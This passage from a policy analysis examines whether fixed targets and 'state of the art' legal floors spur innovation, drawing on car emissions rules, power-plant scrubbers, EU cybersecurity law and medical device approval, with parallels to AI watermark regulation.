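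Time reported that the chairman of General Motors said he was "dismayed" even by the interim limits. But almost all carmakers began fitting converters in the 1975 model year, though their designs differed. General Motors filled its converters with catalyst pellets, while Ford used a single solid block. Honda introduced an engine that burned fuel more cleanly. Oil companies had to supply unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst.

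In 1977 Congress again postponed the hydrocarbon limit, to 1980, and the carbon monoxide limit, to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit for 1981 to 1.0 gram per mile. Most carmakers met the 1981 limits with a three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once. Catalyst manufacturers and other companies outside the car industry had developed the converter's core technology.

Outside companies had offered versions of the converter to California's board in the early 1960s, so the idea was not new in 1970. The Act mainly got engineers to make it durable and carmakers to install it. Grover, in *Knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, similarly finds that such change generally comes more from adapting existing knowledge than from advances in dedicated environmental technology. For AI, this suggests that a fixed target is more likely to work if a promising prototype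 already exists.

### A threat that carmakers partly believed

In Kleit's model of fuel economy standards, companies do less early research the more confident they are of getting relief. The 1970 Act left carmakers unsure whether they would get relief, and *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examines how they responded. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. Kohler, Whitmarsh, Michie and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, report from that study that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect the EPA to enforce the Act. Congress had given the EPA few options. The agency could grant a one-year suspension or apply penalties of up to $10,000 per car, which would have stopped production.

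No government was likely to shut down the whole industry, but a single company could not rely on that. The EPA regarded the technology as available if the models that could pass were enough to meet "basic demand" for new cars. If General Motors and Ford had met the limits, the agency could in principle have enforced them and let Chrysler lose sales. Rivalry made the threat more credible, although Chrysler was largely right about the delays.

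A similar demand for airbags produced much slower results. The US government issued an airbag mandate in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compares the two cases and attributes the difference to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules, rather than to complexity or cost.

The EPA also collected much of its own evidence. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. For the first decision, it ordered eight other carmakers and several catalyst suppliers to provide data, so it did not have to rely on the companies that wanted relief. An AI authority could similarly ask watermark suppliers and rival developers for test results before accepting that a result was infeasible.

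### What carmakers and suppliers patented

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tested whether the car limits increased invention. They searched US patents by keyword and technical class, removed irrelevant patents after reading the abstracts, and found 2,098 successful applications by companies between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the EPA's estimates of the control equipment's cost per car. They compared each year's patents with that cost a year earlier, or with its average over the previous three years.

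Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, after Congress had adopted its two most demanding sets of targets. In the main model, each additional unit of compliance cost was associated with about 6% more patents in 1970–73 and 0.3% more in 1990–93. Between those periods the relationship was mostly weak or absent. Patenting began to fall in the mid-1970s and stayed below fifty patents a year until the late 1980s.

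The decline has two plausible explanations. The delays Congress granted in 1977 made research less urgent, as Kleit's model predicts. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the industry had already developed three-way converters by the mid-1970s and mainly needed time to perfect them. After 1981 the limits did not tighten again for years, so a company that met them gained little by doing better.

Suppliers filed about 55% of the patents and carmakers the rest, and both groups responded in the same two periods. This supports the defenders' claim that a stricter duty attracts outside inventors. But suppliers need cooperation from the companies that will use their work. In 1972 the EPA criticised carmakers for not working closely with suppliers and suggested that this had slowed progress. Carmakers with larger market shares patented more, perhaps because they could spread the cost of research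 over more cars.

The study is less conclusive about cause. Its data start in 1970, so it cannot compare patenting before and after Congress set the first targets. It also has no group of unregulated companies for comparison, and its measure of strictness has only one value per year for the whole industry. General growth in car technology probably does not explain the results, because they held after the researchers accounted for other car patents.

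American companies responded more strongly than foreign ones to the first targets, but did not clearly do so for the 1990 targets. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) call the American companies' lead temporary in the published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*. A company that hopes to profit from a stricter duty may therefore have only a few years before its rivals catch up.

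### Fixed limits and limits that follow the technique

American engineers debated in 1970 whether emission limits should be fixed. Johnson reports that the engineer Phil Myers favoured limits that became stricter as technologies improved and mass production made them cheaper, much like a state-of-the-art floor. Charles Heinen, Chrysler's head of emission control, preferred fixed limits. Congress chose fixed numbers but tightened them several times. The nitrogen oxide limit for cars fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 in the rules for 2004, a cut of about 98%.

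The later reductions required a better converter as well as sensors and computers that continually adjusted the mix of fuel and air. Ford tried an early version of direct fuel injection in the late 1970s but cancelled it because it could not meet the tightening limits. The technique took more than another decade to mature. Tighter limits can therefore encourage better techniques, but they can also eliminate ones that need more time to develop.

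### Sulphur from power plants

Power plants provide a second test because the United States changed the type of rule. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust gas, usually by bringing the gas into contact with limestone. London power stations used scrubbers from 1926, but American power plants had only three commercial units in 1971. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found no more than four US patents a year on sulphur control before 1970, apart from a small rise that began in 1967. After the 1970 Act created a national market, the number never fell below 76 a year.

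The government had paid for research since 1955 without producing a similar increase. In the widest set of patents, the timing of new laws explained 39% of the variation from year to year, while public research spending explained 4%. These figures probably overstate the difference. The researchers decided how long inventors were likely to respond to each law, which gave them some freedom to fit the data. Public research may also have helped engineers in ways patents don't record, such as through a government-funded conference that experts called essential to the technology.

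A stricter rule also changed what inventors worked on. In 1979 the EPA required new coal plants to remove 70% to 90% of their potential sulphur emissions. Washing sulphur out of coal before burning it removes less than 30%, so it was no longer enough on its own. Patents on such methods fell sharply, and inventors turned to dry scrubbers, which removed 80% to 90%. The prospect of a law had some effect too. Patents peaked in 1988, when Congress was considering a bill it never passed.

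From 1995, a 1990 act of Congress instead let plants buy and sell permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Taylor and colleagues argue that permit trading produced no more innovation than the older standards. By 1989 the best scrubbers already removed 95% of the sulphur. The cost of building a standard scrubber had halved over twenty years, and most of the fall in scrubber costs came before permit trading. Many companies met the new requirements by switching to low-sulphur coal, so scrubber makers sold fewer units than they had expected.

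Lee and colleagues cite Popp (2003) as evidence that standards encourage innovation. Popp studied how new patents affected scrubbers in individual plants. Before 1990, new patents made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to increase the share of sulphur they removed, whereas patents after 1990 did improve removal. This fits the argument for charges, because permits, like charges, put a price on every tonne emitted.

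The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Taylor and colleagues measured the number of inventions and the performance of newly built scrubbers, while Popp measured how new knowledge affected plants in operation. Standards created the market and most of the early progress, but permits gave plants that already complied a reason to remove more sulphur. Like the early sulphur standards, a fixed 90% target for watermarks could give developers who already meet it no reason to improve further.

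Results from other countries support the claim about standards. A patent study that Hounshell co-wrote found that in Japan, Germany and the United States, innovation in controlling nitrogen oxides from power plants came only after strict rules were in place.

### California's electric car mandate

A fixed target can also demand too much. In 1990 California's air regulator required cars with no exhaust emissions to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars, which nobody then made in large numbers.

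In 1995 an expert panel told the regulator that suitable batteries would not be ready for 1998. The next year, the regulator dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 in return for carmakers' promise to put a limited number of electric cars on the road. It later let carmakers meet most of the 10% target with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Carmakers sued over a further revision, and in 2003 the regulator let them meet much of the remaining duty with a few hundred fuel-cell cars.

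ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) attributes the retreat to carmakers' inability to build compliant cars at a reasonable cost. It contrasts this with scrubbers, which became relatively cheap despite predictions that the rules would bankrupt the industry. As their deadlines approached, the converter was also closer to ready than the electric car. By 1973 several test cars had met the 1975 limits or come close, whereas a competitive electric car still needed a much better battery, which depended on advances in chemistry that carmakers did not control.

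The mandate did produce some research. General Motors leased its EV1 electric car from 1996, and other carmakers built small numbers of their own. It is hard to know how much more they would have done if they had expected the regulator to enforce its original target. Each concession may have made the next seem more likely, but enforcement could have forced carmakers to sell electric cars at a heavy loss or restrict their other sales. California later tightened the requirement again, and in 2022 set a target of 100% zero-emission or plug-in hybrid sales by 2035. Congress voted to block that rule in 2025, and California challenged the decision in court.

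The closest AI parallel is a target requiring watermarks to survive redrawing, set before anyone knows whether they can. If they cannot, the authority must either ban the products or postpone the deadline. It could reduce this risk by setting the target only after independent tests have found a prototype that comes close to meeting it.

### Passing the test without the technique

A company can also meet a fixed target by making its product perform differently during the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software, which lawyers call a *defeat device*, ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. According to the EPA, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit in normal driving.

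Volkswagen's engineers could have met the limit with more effective controls, but these would have added cost or made the cars less convenient. Johnson notes that nitrogen oxide controls generally involve trade-offs with performance and fuel economy, and says Volkswagen chose to put what it saw as customers' preferences ahead of the law. Unlike the German carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks, the software hid a breach of the limits.

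In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines had already settled American allegations that their software controlled nitrogen oxides in the official test but not during steady motorway driving. In both this case and Volkswagen's, the companies knew the tests in advance. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU added road tests to its approval process in 2017.

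Defeat devices show that lower emissions in tests can overstate progress. Similarly, an AI developer that knew which edits a tester would apply could make a watermark that survived those edits and few others. A state-of-the-art floor has the same problem if an authority relies on a known test to decide whether a company meets it. Defeat devices do not show that fixed targets prevent innovation, since many companies met the same emissions limits honestly.

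### The US test of an "adequately demonstrated" system

The 1970 Act also contained a less ambitious rule for new factories and power plants. The EPA must base emission limits for these plants on the best system of emission reduction that it considers "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. This rule resembles a state-of-the-art floor, and it was the basis for the early scrubber standards. The sulphur evidence therefore shows that a rule tied to existing techniques can also encourage improvement, at least if few companies use those techniques yet.

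American courts have read the phrase flexibly. In *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit required a system to be "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient" and not exorbitantly costly. It did not require the system to be in routine use. In another case that year, the same court allowed the EPA to consider what it could fairly predict for the plants the rule would cover.

Power companies argued in the 1970s that scrubbers did not meet even this test. The EPA wanted to prove that scrubbers worked before courts considered the question again, so it paid for three prototypes at a power station in Kentucky and greatly increased its research spending, which peaked in 1975. This public money helped turn a disputed technique into a legal requirement, so the industry could not avoid a stricter duty by declining to demonstrate scrubbers itself.

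The same wording has caused a dispute over carbon capture. In 2024 the EPA decided, partly on the basis of a few existing projects, that capturing 90% of a plant's carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated, and it based limits for some coal and gas plants on that. Although the technique had changed little a year later, the agency, under a new administration, proposed in June 2025 to repeal those limits, partly because it no longer considered 90% capture adequately demonstrated. A company deciding whether to invest in a technique that might become a legal requirement therefore has to predict the regulator's judgement as well as its own engineers' progress.

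### Extra time for companies that try something new

If a plant owner chooses a promising but unproven technique and it fails, the plant breaches the limit. In 1977 Congress tried to reduce this risk with *innovation waivers*, which let the EPA exempt a new plant from the ordinary limits while the plant tried a system that nobody had adequately demonstrated. The system had to be likely to cut emissions further than the standard required, or to achieve the same cut at lower cost.

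The EPA granted only a few such waivers, including one for a coal-cleaning system at the Homer City power station in Pennsylvania and some for paint lines at General Motors factories. The conditions help explain why. A waiver needed the consent of the state's governor and ended four years after the plant opened or seven years after the EPA granted it, whichever came first, if not sooner. The EPA could grant only as many waivers as it needed to find out whether a system worked, so a company could not count on getting one. If the trial succeeded, the system could become the basis for a stricter standard, and the company would have paid to test a technique for its competitors.

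Waivers also did not make the underlying standard more demanding, and a plant that can comply with ordinary equipment has little reason to apply for one, however generous its terms. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) reviewed ten regulations and, according to Taylor and colleagues' summary, found that a relatively strict rule seemed necessary for more ambitious innovation. They also thought that too much uncertainty could stop innovation, while too little would encourage only "minimum compliance technology".

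### The EU's best available techniques

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive bases its rules for about 50,000 large industrial sites and farms on *best available techniques*. A technique is available if companies in the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody uses it in their own country. EU officials in Seville work with member states, companies and environmental groups to identify these techniques from data on existing plants. The European Commission then adopts the emission levels that the techniques can achieve, and sites normally have four years to comply.

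This process spreads good techniques, but it could also create a ratchet. A site that reports unusually low emissions provides evidence for a stricter level, which its owner may then have to meet at all its sites. The process is also slow. The EU aims to review each set of techniques every eight years, so an inventor may wait years before the law creates a market for a better technique.

The documents also list *emerging techniques*, which are not yet commercially developed but could protect the environment better, or equally well at lower cost. Listing them does not make them compulsory. A 2024 revision of the directive gave companies more reason to try them. A site can now get an exemption of up to two years to test one, up from nine months. A site that commits to the better emission levels expected from an emerging technique can get six years to comply instead of four. Unlike a feasibility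 limit, this extra time gives companies a reason to aim beyond current techniques.

The revision also created an innovation centre, INCITE, which opened in Seville in 2024. It collects evidence on new techniques, including how close they are to commercial use and how well they perform. The Commission must consider its findings when deciding which industries to review and when revising the list of techniques. INCITE can therefore draw attention to a technique from a small supplier or a university even if large companies ignore it. It cannot make the technique compulsory, and it still depends partly on companies to provide data and try techniques at full scale.

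## Whose practice counts as the state of the art? Evidence from cybersecurity law

INCITE can publicise a better technique, but somebody still has to decide when every company must match it. The timing depends on whether the law defines the state of the art by the practice of ordinary companies, leading companies or researchers.

An American court faced this choice in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York each lost a barge in a gale. The tugs had passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, without a working radio to hear the forecast (Hand, 1932). Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could say it had done what most others did. In a passage reproduced in Whitney's *Case brief*, Judge Hand answered that an industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that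 courts must decide what care requires.

The decision is narrower than people often assume. Radios were cheap, fairly reliable and on sale, so the owner only had to buy them. The trial judge had also found that nearly all coastal tugs carried a radio, usually because the master had brought one aboard. The masters of these two tugs had radios too, but neither radio worked.

### Three grades in German law

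German law names three levels a court might choose. The *generally accepted rules of technology* are methods that most practitioners use and trust. The *state of the art* covers advanced methods that have been shown to work in practice, even if few companies use them. The *state of science and technology* follows the latest research.

The Federal Constitutional Court compared the three grades in its Kalkar decision of 1978. A farmer had challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses. According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, the law required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court held that parliament could leave something so important to such an open phrase, because a detailed rule would soon fall behind research. According to a translation published by the University of Texas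 School of Law, the court added that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine a policy if unforeseen developments call it into question.

The court explained what each grade demands of an authority. To apply the generally accepted rules, officials only need to find out what most practitioners think, but the law then always lags behind new techniques. To apply the state of the art, they have to take sides when engineers disagree. Under the "state of science and technology" standard, a reactor needs every precaution that current research shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build one of these precautions, the authority must refuse the licence.

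The highest grade therefore sets a stricter standard and can also rule out activities whose risks are unacceptable, although the court accepted that some remote risks would remain. In a lecture on technical safety law, Marburger (1981) explains such differences by the principle that the law requires more effort to prevent damage when the possible damage is more extensive.

The table illustrates the grades with multi-factor login, in which users prove their identity with something besides a password. The examples are not official classifications.

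| Grade | Whose view counts | Staff login to hospital records | If no adequate technique exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners | A password and a code from a phone app | The hospital owes nothing more |
| State of the art | Leading companies and specialists | A physical security key that does not work on a fake login page | The hospital owes nothing more |
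| State of science and technology | Researchers | Whatever research shows to be necessary, such as protection against attackers who take over a session after login | The hospital may not run the system |

Measures move up the table's first column as they spread. Companies were selling devices that generated one-time codes in the 1980s, long before most offices used them. Google had given its staff physical keys by 2017, and a year later it said that nobody had since taken over an employee's work account by phishing (tricking someone into revealing login details). A floor based on leading practice could have required such keys from about that time, while one based on common practice would have accepted codes for years longer.

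The AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art" combines the wording of the two lower German grades. The Act's standard is probably closer to the lowest grade, because the Commission's definition requires acceptance as good practice. The GPAI Code's "forefront" is closer to the highest grade but does not carry the automatic ban.

### State of the art, weighed against cost

EU security law mostly uses the middle term, "state of the art", and usually weighs it against cost. Under Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that handles personal data must provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of implementation. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets a similar duty for 18 critical sectors, such as energy and health. Companies in those sectors must also consider relevant standards and, where appropriate,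 use measures such as multi-factor login.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers products such as routers and software, is stricter in places. Its clause on encryption by "state of the art mechanisms" does not mention cost. The Act also bars manufacturers from selling products with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, although both requirements depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment. Most of the Act's duties are due to start in December 2027.

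Because cost also matters, a technique can be state of the art without being compulsory for everyone. Suppose security keys cost €50 per person. A hospital with 2,000 staff would pay €100,000, which is hard to call excessive for protecting patient records, but a sports club could reasonably use codes instead. If a supplier then cuts the price to €5, the club has a much weaker excuse for not using keys. Cheaper techniques can therefore make the duty stricter, as they could under Britain's pollution rules.

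### Who decides what the words mean

*What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, acknowledges that the GDPR and national laws require the state of the art without explaining it in detail. Private experts have filled much of the gap. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, set up a task force in 2015, when a German security law took effect, according to its *State of the art*. The resulting guideline rates individual measures by how widely experts recognise them and how well they have worked in practice.

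The guideline is not binding, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it. TeleTrusT (2023) lists contributors from law firms and from security companies such as CrowdStrike and Hornetsecurity. Like other specialist suppliers, security companies gain from a stricter duty, so any bias they have is towards a higher level.

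The German law of 2015 gave regulated companies more influence by letting operators of critical infrastructure propose standards for their own sector, which the national cybersecurity agency then checked. For cloud providers and other digital infrastructure, the European Commission wrote more detailed NIS2 requirements itself in 2024, and ENISA has published technical guidance on them. A company's duty can therefore depend on whether its suppliers, its own industry or a public authority wrote the document that inspectors use.

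### Fines for missing old measures

Authorities rarely need to decide what the most advanced technique is when they impose fines. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €91 million, in part for storing some users' passwords in readable form, even though computer systems had been scrambling stored passwords since the 1970s.

The UK kept Article 32 after leaving the EU, and in March 2025 its data protection authority fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million. In 2022 attackers had entered the systems of its health subsidiary through a customer account without multi-factor login. They took data on 79,404 people and disrupted services of the National Health Service. Advanced had introduced multi-factor login on many but not all of its systems. The account used neither codes nor physical keys, so the authority did not have to decide whether codes were good enough.

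A German court was more lenient towards an established practice. The telecoms company 1&1 had given customer information to callers who provided a customer's name and date of birth, and in 2019 the federal data protection authority fined it €9.55 million. In 2020 a court in Bonn agreed that this broke the law but cut the fine to €900,000, partly because nobody had objected to the practice for years. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, custom was not a complete defence.

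No prominent GDPR fine appears to have punished a company for failing to use a new security technique. One reason is that attackers usually get in through basic weaknesses, so authorities seldom have to decide whether a company should have used a newer technique. An authority also has an easier case in court if it can point to a measure that thousands of similar companies already use. The inventor of a better login method therefore cannot expect fines to bring in customers until the method is well established.

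### Making the party with the weaker technique pay

The American card-payment networks tried a rule that compared two parties instead of measuring everyone against a general standard. When criminals copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop, the bank that had issued the card generally bore the loss. Chips are much harder to copy than stripes, and from October 2015 the shop bore the loss if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could not read chips.

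The card networks set the rule themselves, so no regulator had to define the state of the art. Visa reported that the number of US shops accepting its chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than three million by the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three quarters in shops that had switched to chips. Some fraud moved online, where chips do not help. The networks postponed the rule for fuel pumps from 2017 to 2021, partly because new pumps were expensive and equipment was scarce.

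This is strong evidence of adoption, but chips were not new, since French banks had put them on their cards by the early 1990s. Most American banks also chose not to require a PIN, which would have made stolen cards harder to use. Once a shop could read chips, the rule gave it little reason to adopt anything better. The banks had more reason to look for improvements, because they still paid for counterfeit fraud when both they and the shop had adopted chips. Their incentive resembles the one that supporters of strict liability want to create.

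### More patents, or more compliance software?

If a state-of-the-art floor encouraged research, patents on security techniques might have risen after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared European patent applications in computer security and cryptography for 2015–17 with those for 2019–22. Applications from the EU grew by 22.6% and those from the US by 47.4%. Among applications with applicants from several countries, or inventors from at least three, those from the EU grew faster, by 70.9% compared with 44.2% for those from the US.

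Tomić and Dragičević treat these international patents as higher quality, but the patents may only show that European companies collaborated more across borders. A further test, which compared the EU with a weighted combination of the US and Japan, put the EU's share of these patents 4.6 percentage points below the level expected without the GDPR, but the difference was not statistically significant. American companies that serve European customers also have to follow the GDPR. If it led them to patent more, comparing the EU with the US would hide part of the effect.

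*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) partly avoided this problem by comparing companies outside the EU that were more and less exposed to EU privacy regulation. The data covered 276,638 patenting companies in 31 countries between 2011 and 2020. Total patents did not change significantly. But privacy-related patents increased among companies in industries that relied more on IT imports from the EU, and these companies also spent about 7% more on research. Companies in industries that sold more IT services to European consumers showed no significant increase in privacy-related patents or research spending.

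This is the best evidence that the GDPR led to some research, but it is fragile. The privacy-patent result rests on only 2,295 observations, and Frey and Presidente do not necessarily consider the relationship causal. They also think that most of the investment was a one-off adjustment, whereas a floor that kept rewarding better techniques should produce a lasting increase. One patent they describe covers a tool for managing people's consent to data sharing, which helps a company comply but does not make the data harder to steal.

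Innovation surveys also suggest that companies mainly adjusted existing products. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) used a German survey to compare companies before and after the GDPR, and found more innovation activity overall but a shift away from radical innovation. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, report that this shift was small, with sales of products new to the company but not to the market rising by 1.8% and sales of products new to the market falling by 0.9%. They also trace a new compliance-software industry, much of it American, to the GDPR. This fits the defenders' claim that a duty attracts outside suppliers, though those suppliers may not be improving security.

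The GDPR also restricts how companies use personal data, and these restrictions may have influenced research more than Article 32 has. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) looked at AI patents from 57 countries. Applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents on methods that need less data and fewer on methods that need a lot. Making data harder to use gives companies a reason to develop methods that need less of it, even if the law doesn't refer to the state of the art.

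The evidence for adoption is stronger but still indirect. The Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of a European marketing federation's members, in which 92% of organisations used techniques such as anonymisation to help them comply with the GDPR. High costs and a shortage of specialist suppliers often limited adoption. Martin and von Grafenstein cite an industry survey in which almost 80% of German companies had not fully implemented the GDPR six years after it took effect.

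Adoption may have reduced successful attacks. A study co-written by Fabio Motoki found that US companies subject to the GDPR became less likely to report a data breach, according to the trade publication Power Systems Design. The fall seemed to come from fewer breaches involving hacking and malware, which Motoki said might reflect more spending on security. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that companies raised cyber-related investment in US states with stricter breach-disclosure laws. Such laws make poor security embarrassing and expensive without setting a technical level. Neither finding separates spending on new techniques from spending on existing products, so the security evidence is much stronger for adoption than for research.

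### When an accepted technique fails

A floor can also rise when someone shows that an accepted technique is weaker than people thought. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had advised an immediate move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist future quantum computers. The new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

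Until then, most organisations had expected to have years to switch. An EU plan from 2025 gave high-risk systems until the end of 2030 and many others until 2035, and the UK's cybersecurity agency also set a 2035 deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Under Article 32, a company that holds sensitive data and follows a plan from early 2026 may soon have to explain why it is not moving faster, even though the law has not changed. It can still cite cost, and it may have to wait for suppliers to update their products. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies will not publish their methods, which makes it harder for others to judge how urgent the change is.

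The legal minimum can rise this quickly only because the replacement already exists. The US standards institute NIST invited researchers to propose post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. University and company teams from many countries designed the candidates and spent years trying to break each other's. They were preparing for quantum computers, and the project began before the GDPR applied, so Article 32 cannot have prompted it. Without that work, companies would have had nothing better to adopt after the discovery of the weaknesses.

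The years of testing also show why it is risky to set the legal minimum too close to the latest research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use. If the law had required companies to adopt the newest schemes as soon as experts considered them promising, some might already have been relying on HAWK.

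## Does comparison with existing products raise or freeze the level? Evidence from medical device law

A promising medical device can fail years after doctors start to rely on it, so device law tends to compare new products with those already in use instead of with the latest research. Whether this raises or freezes the level of safety depends on which products the manufacturer has to compare with and who has to act when a better one appears.

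### The EU's acceptability test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sets requirements similar to those in Article 9(5) of the AI Act. A device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Manufacturers must also reduce risks "as far as possible", which means as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer does not have to add a thicker coating that would make a heart catheter less likely to break but too stiff to reach the heart. The definition of "as far as possible" does not mention cost, which Article 50(2) of the AI Act lets companies weigh.

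Under the same annex, manufacturers must try safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and can rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. The risk left after these steps must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. According to a recital in the European Union's sister regulation on diagnostic tests, manufacturers should take the state of the art into account when they reduce risks as far as possible.

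This is an acceptability gate, but what counts as acceptable depends partly on existing techniques. An artificial heart that causes many strokes may be acceptable if the patient would otherwise die. Once a safer one is on sale, the first may fail the test even though it has not changed.

Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. BSI's *Standards and the state of the art* shows that the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 defines the state of the art in almost the same words as the European Commission does for the AI Act. In both, the term means accepted good practice, not necessarily the most advanced solution.

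EU guidance treats the newest edition of a standard as reflecting the state of the art, even if the EU has not yet published a reference to it. A manufacturer that follows an old edition is therefore less protected than it would be if only editions with a published reference counted. But BSI points out that following the newest edition does not prove that a device complies with the law.

### A hip implant and its rivals

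To show that a device's risks are acceptable, its manufacturer has to set measures of safety and performance in advance, find out what current treatments achieve on them, and compare its own data with those results. For riskier devices, an independent approval body called a *notified body* checks the comparison. The manufacturer has to keep collecting data after the device goes on sale.

Hip implants are judged partly by their revision rate, the share of patients who need another operation to replace all or part of the implant. National registries record these operations, so a manufacturer can compare its implant with its rivals'. In 2000 NICE, which advises Britain's health service, recommended implants with a revision rate of 10% or less at ten years. In 2014 it lowered the figure to 5% because registry data showed that many implants did better than the old benchmark. NICE's advice guides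 hospitals' choices and is not part of device law, but the change shows how better implants can lead to a stricter benchmark.

Suppose 4.5% of patients with an invented implant need a revision within ten years.

| Typical revision rate of comparable implants | Revision rate of the invented implant | Difference per 10,000 patients | Manufacturer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 50 fewer operations | Better than its rivals |
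| 3%, after better implants enter the market | 4.5% | 150 more operations | Has to justify the difference, improve the implant or limit its use |

The implant went from better than average to worse than average between the two rows, although its manufacturer did nothing wrong. A company that develops a better implant can therefore make approval harder for its rivals, as in Puller's model, and for its own older products.

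The comparison is less precise than it looks in the table. If the 4.5% comes from 18 revisions among 400 patients, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.9% to 7.0%. The manufacturer could then argue that its implant may be as good as the new ones. With 180 revisions among 4,000 patients, the interval would be about 3.9% to 5.2%, and that argument would fail. A manufacturer can also dispute which implants are comparable, since younger and more active patients tend to wear out their implants sooner.

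The benchmark also moves slowly, because an implant launched in 2016 could not have ten-year results before 2026. The delay gives rivals time to catch up and reduces the inventor's reward, but it also protects patients from designs that only look better. Manufacturers promoted metal-on-metal hips partly because they expected them to wear less. DePuy recalled its ASR model in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed revision surgery within five years.

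### When nobody has time to check

It is too early to tell whether the Medical Device Regulation leads companies to develop better implants, partly because many devices are still on sale under certificates from the old rules. The regulation has applied since May 2021, and the last old certificates were supposed to expire by May 2024. But notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules, and there were too few to handle the work. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates.

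In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed. Most implants and other high-risk devices got until the end of 2027, and many others until the end of 2028. The Commission blamed the shortage of notified bodies, but also manufacturers that had not prepared. As in Kleit's model, companies that had paid to comply early gained less than they had expected. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties too.

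The extension applies only if a manufacturer makes no significant change to the device's design or purpose. A company that substantially improved the design of an old hip implant could therefore lose the extra time and need a new certificate before selling the new version. The condition is a sensible precaution against untested changes, but it also rewards companies for leaving old designs alone.

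The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in December, would simplify the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after at most five years. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, which would free staff to assess new ones. But renewal also makes a notified body recheck whether a device still compares well with its rivals. If the periodic reviews were less thorough, the implant with a 4.5% revision rate could stay on sale long after better ones had become normal.

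### Equivalence to an older device

In the United States, most medical devices that need a review reach the market through the *510(k)* route. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the predicate. If the predicate is unsafe or ineffective, the new device may be too.

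The manufacturer chooses the predicate. The maker of a new hip implant could therefore compare it with one that has a 5% revision rate, even if surgeons can already buy implants with a rate of 3%. The legal minimum does not rise when a better implant appears, because the older one usually remains available as a predicate.

In 2018 the FDA reported that nearly 20% of the devices it was clearing through this route relied on predicates more than ten years old. A predicate's own chain of predicates can go back much further. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 183 later meshes back to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before the modern device law of 1976. It found no clinical data in the FDA's public summaries for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, and six of those summaries were missing. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the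 United States* traced devices cleared in 2020 back to the earliest years of the FDA's database.

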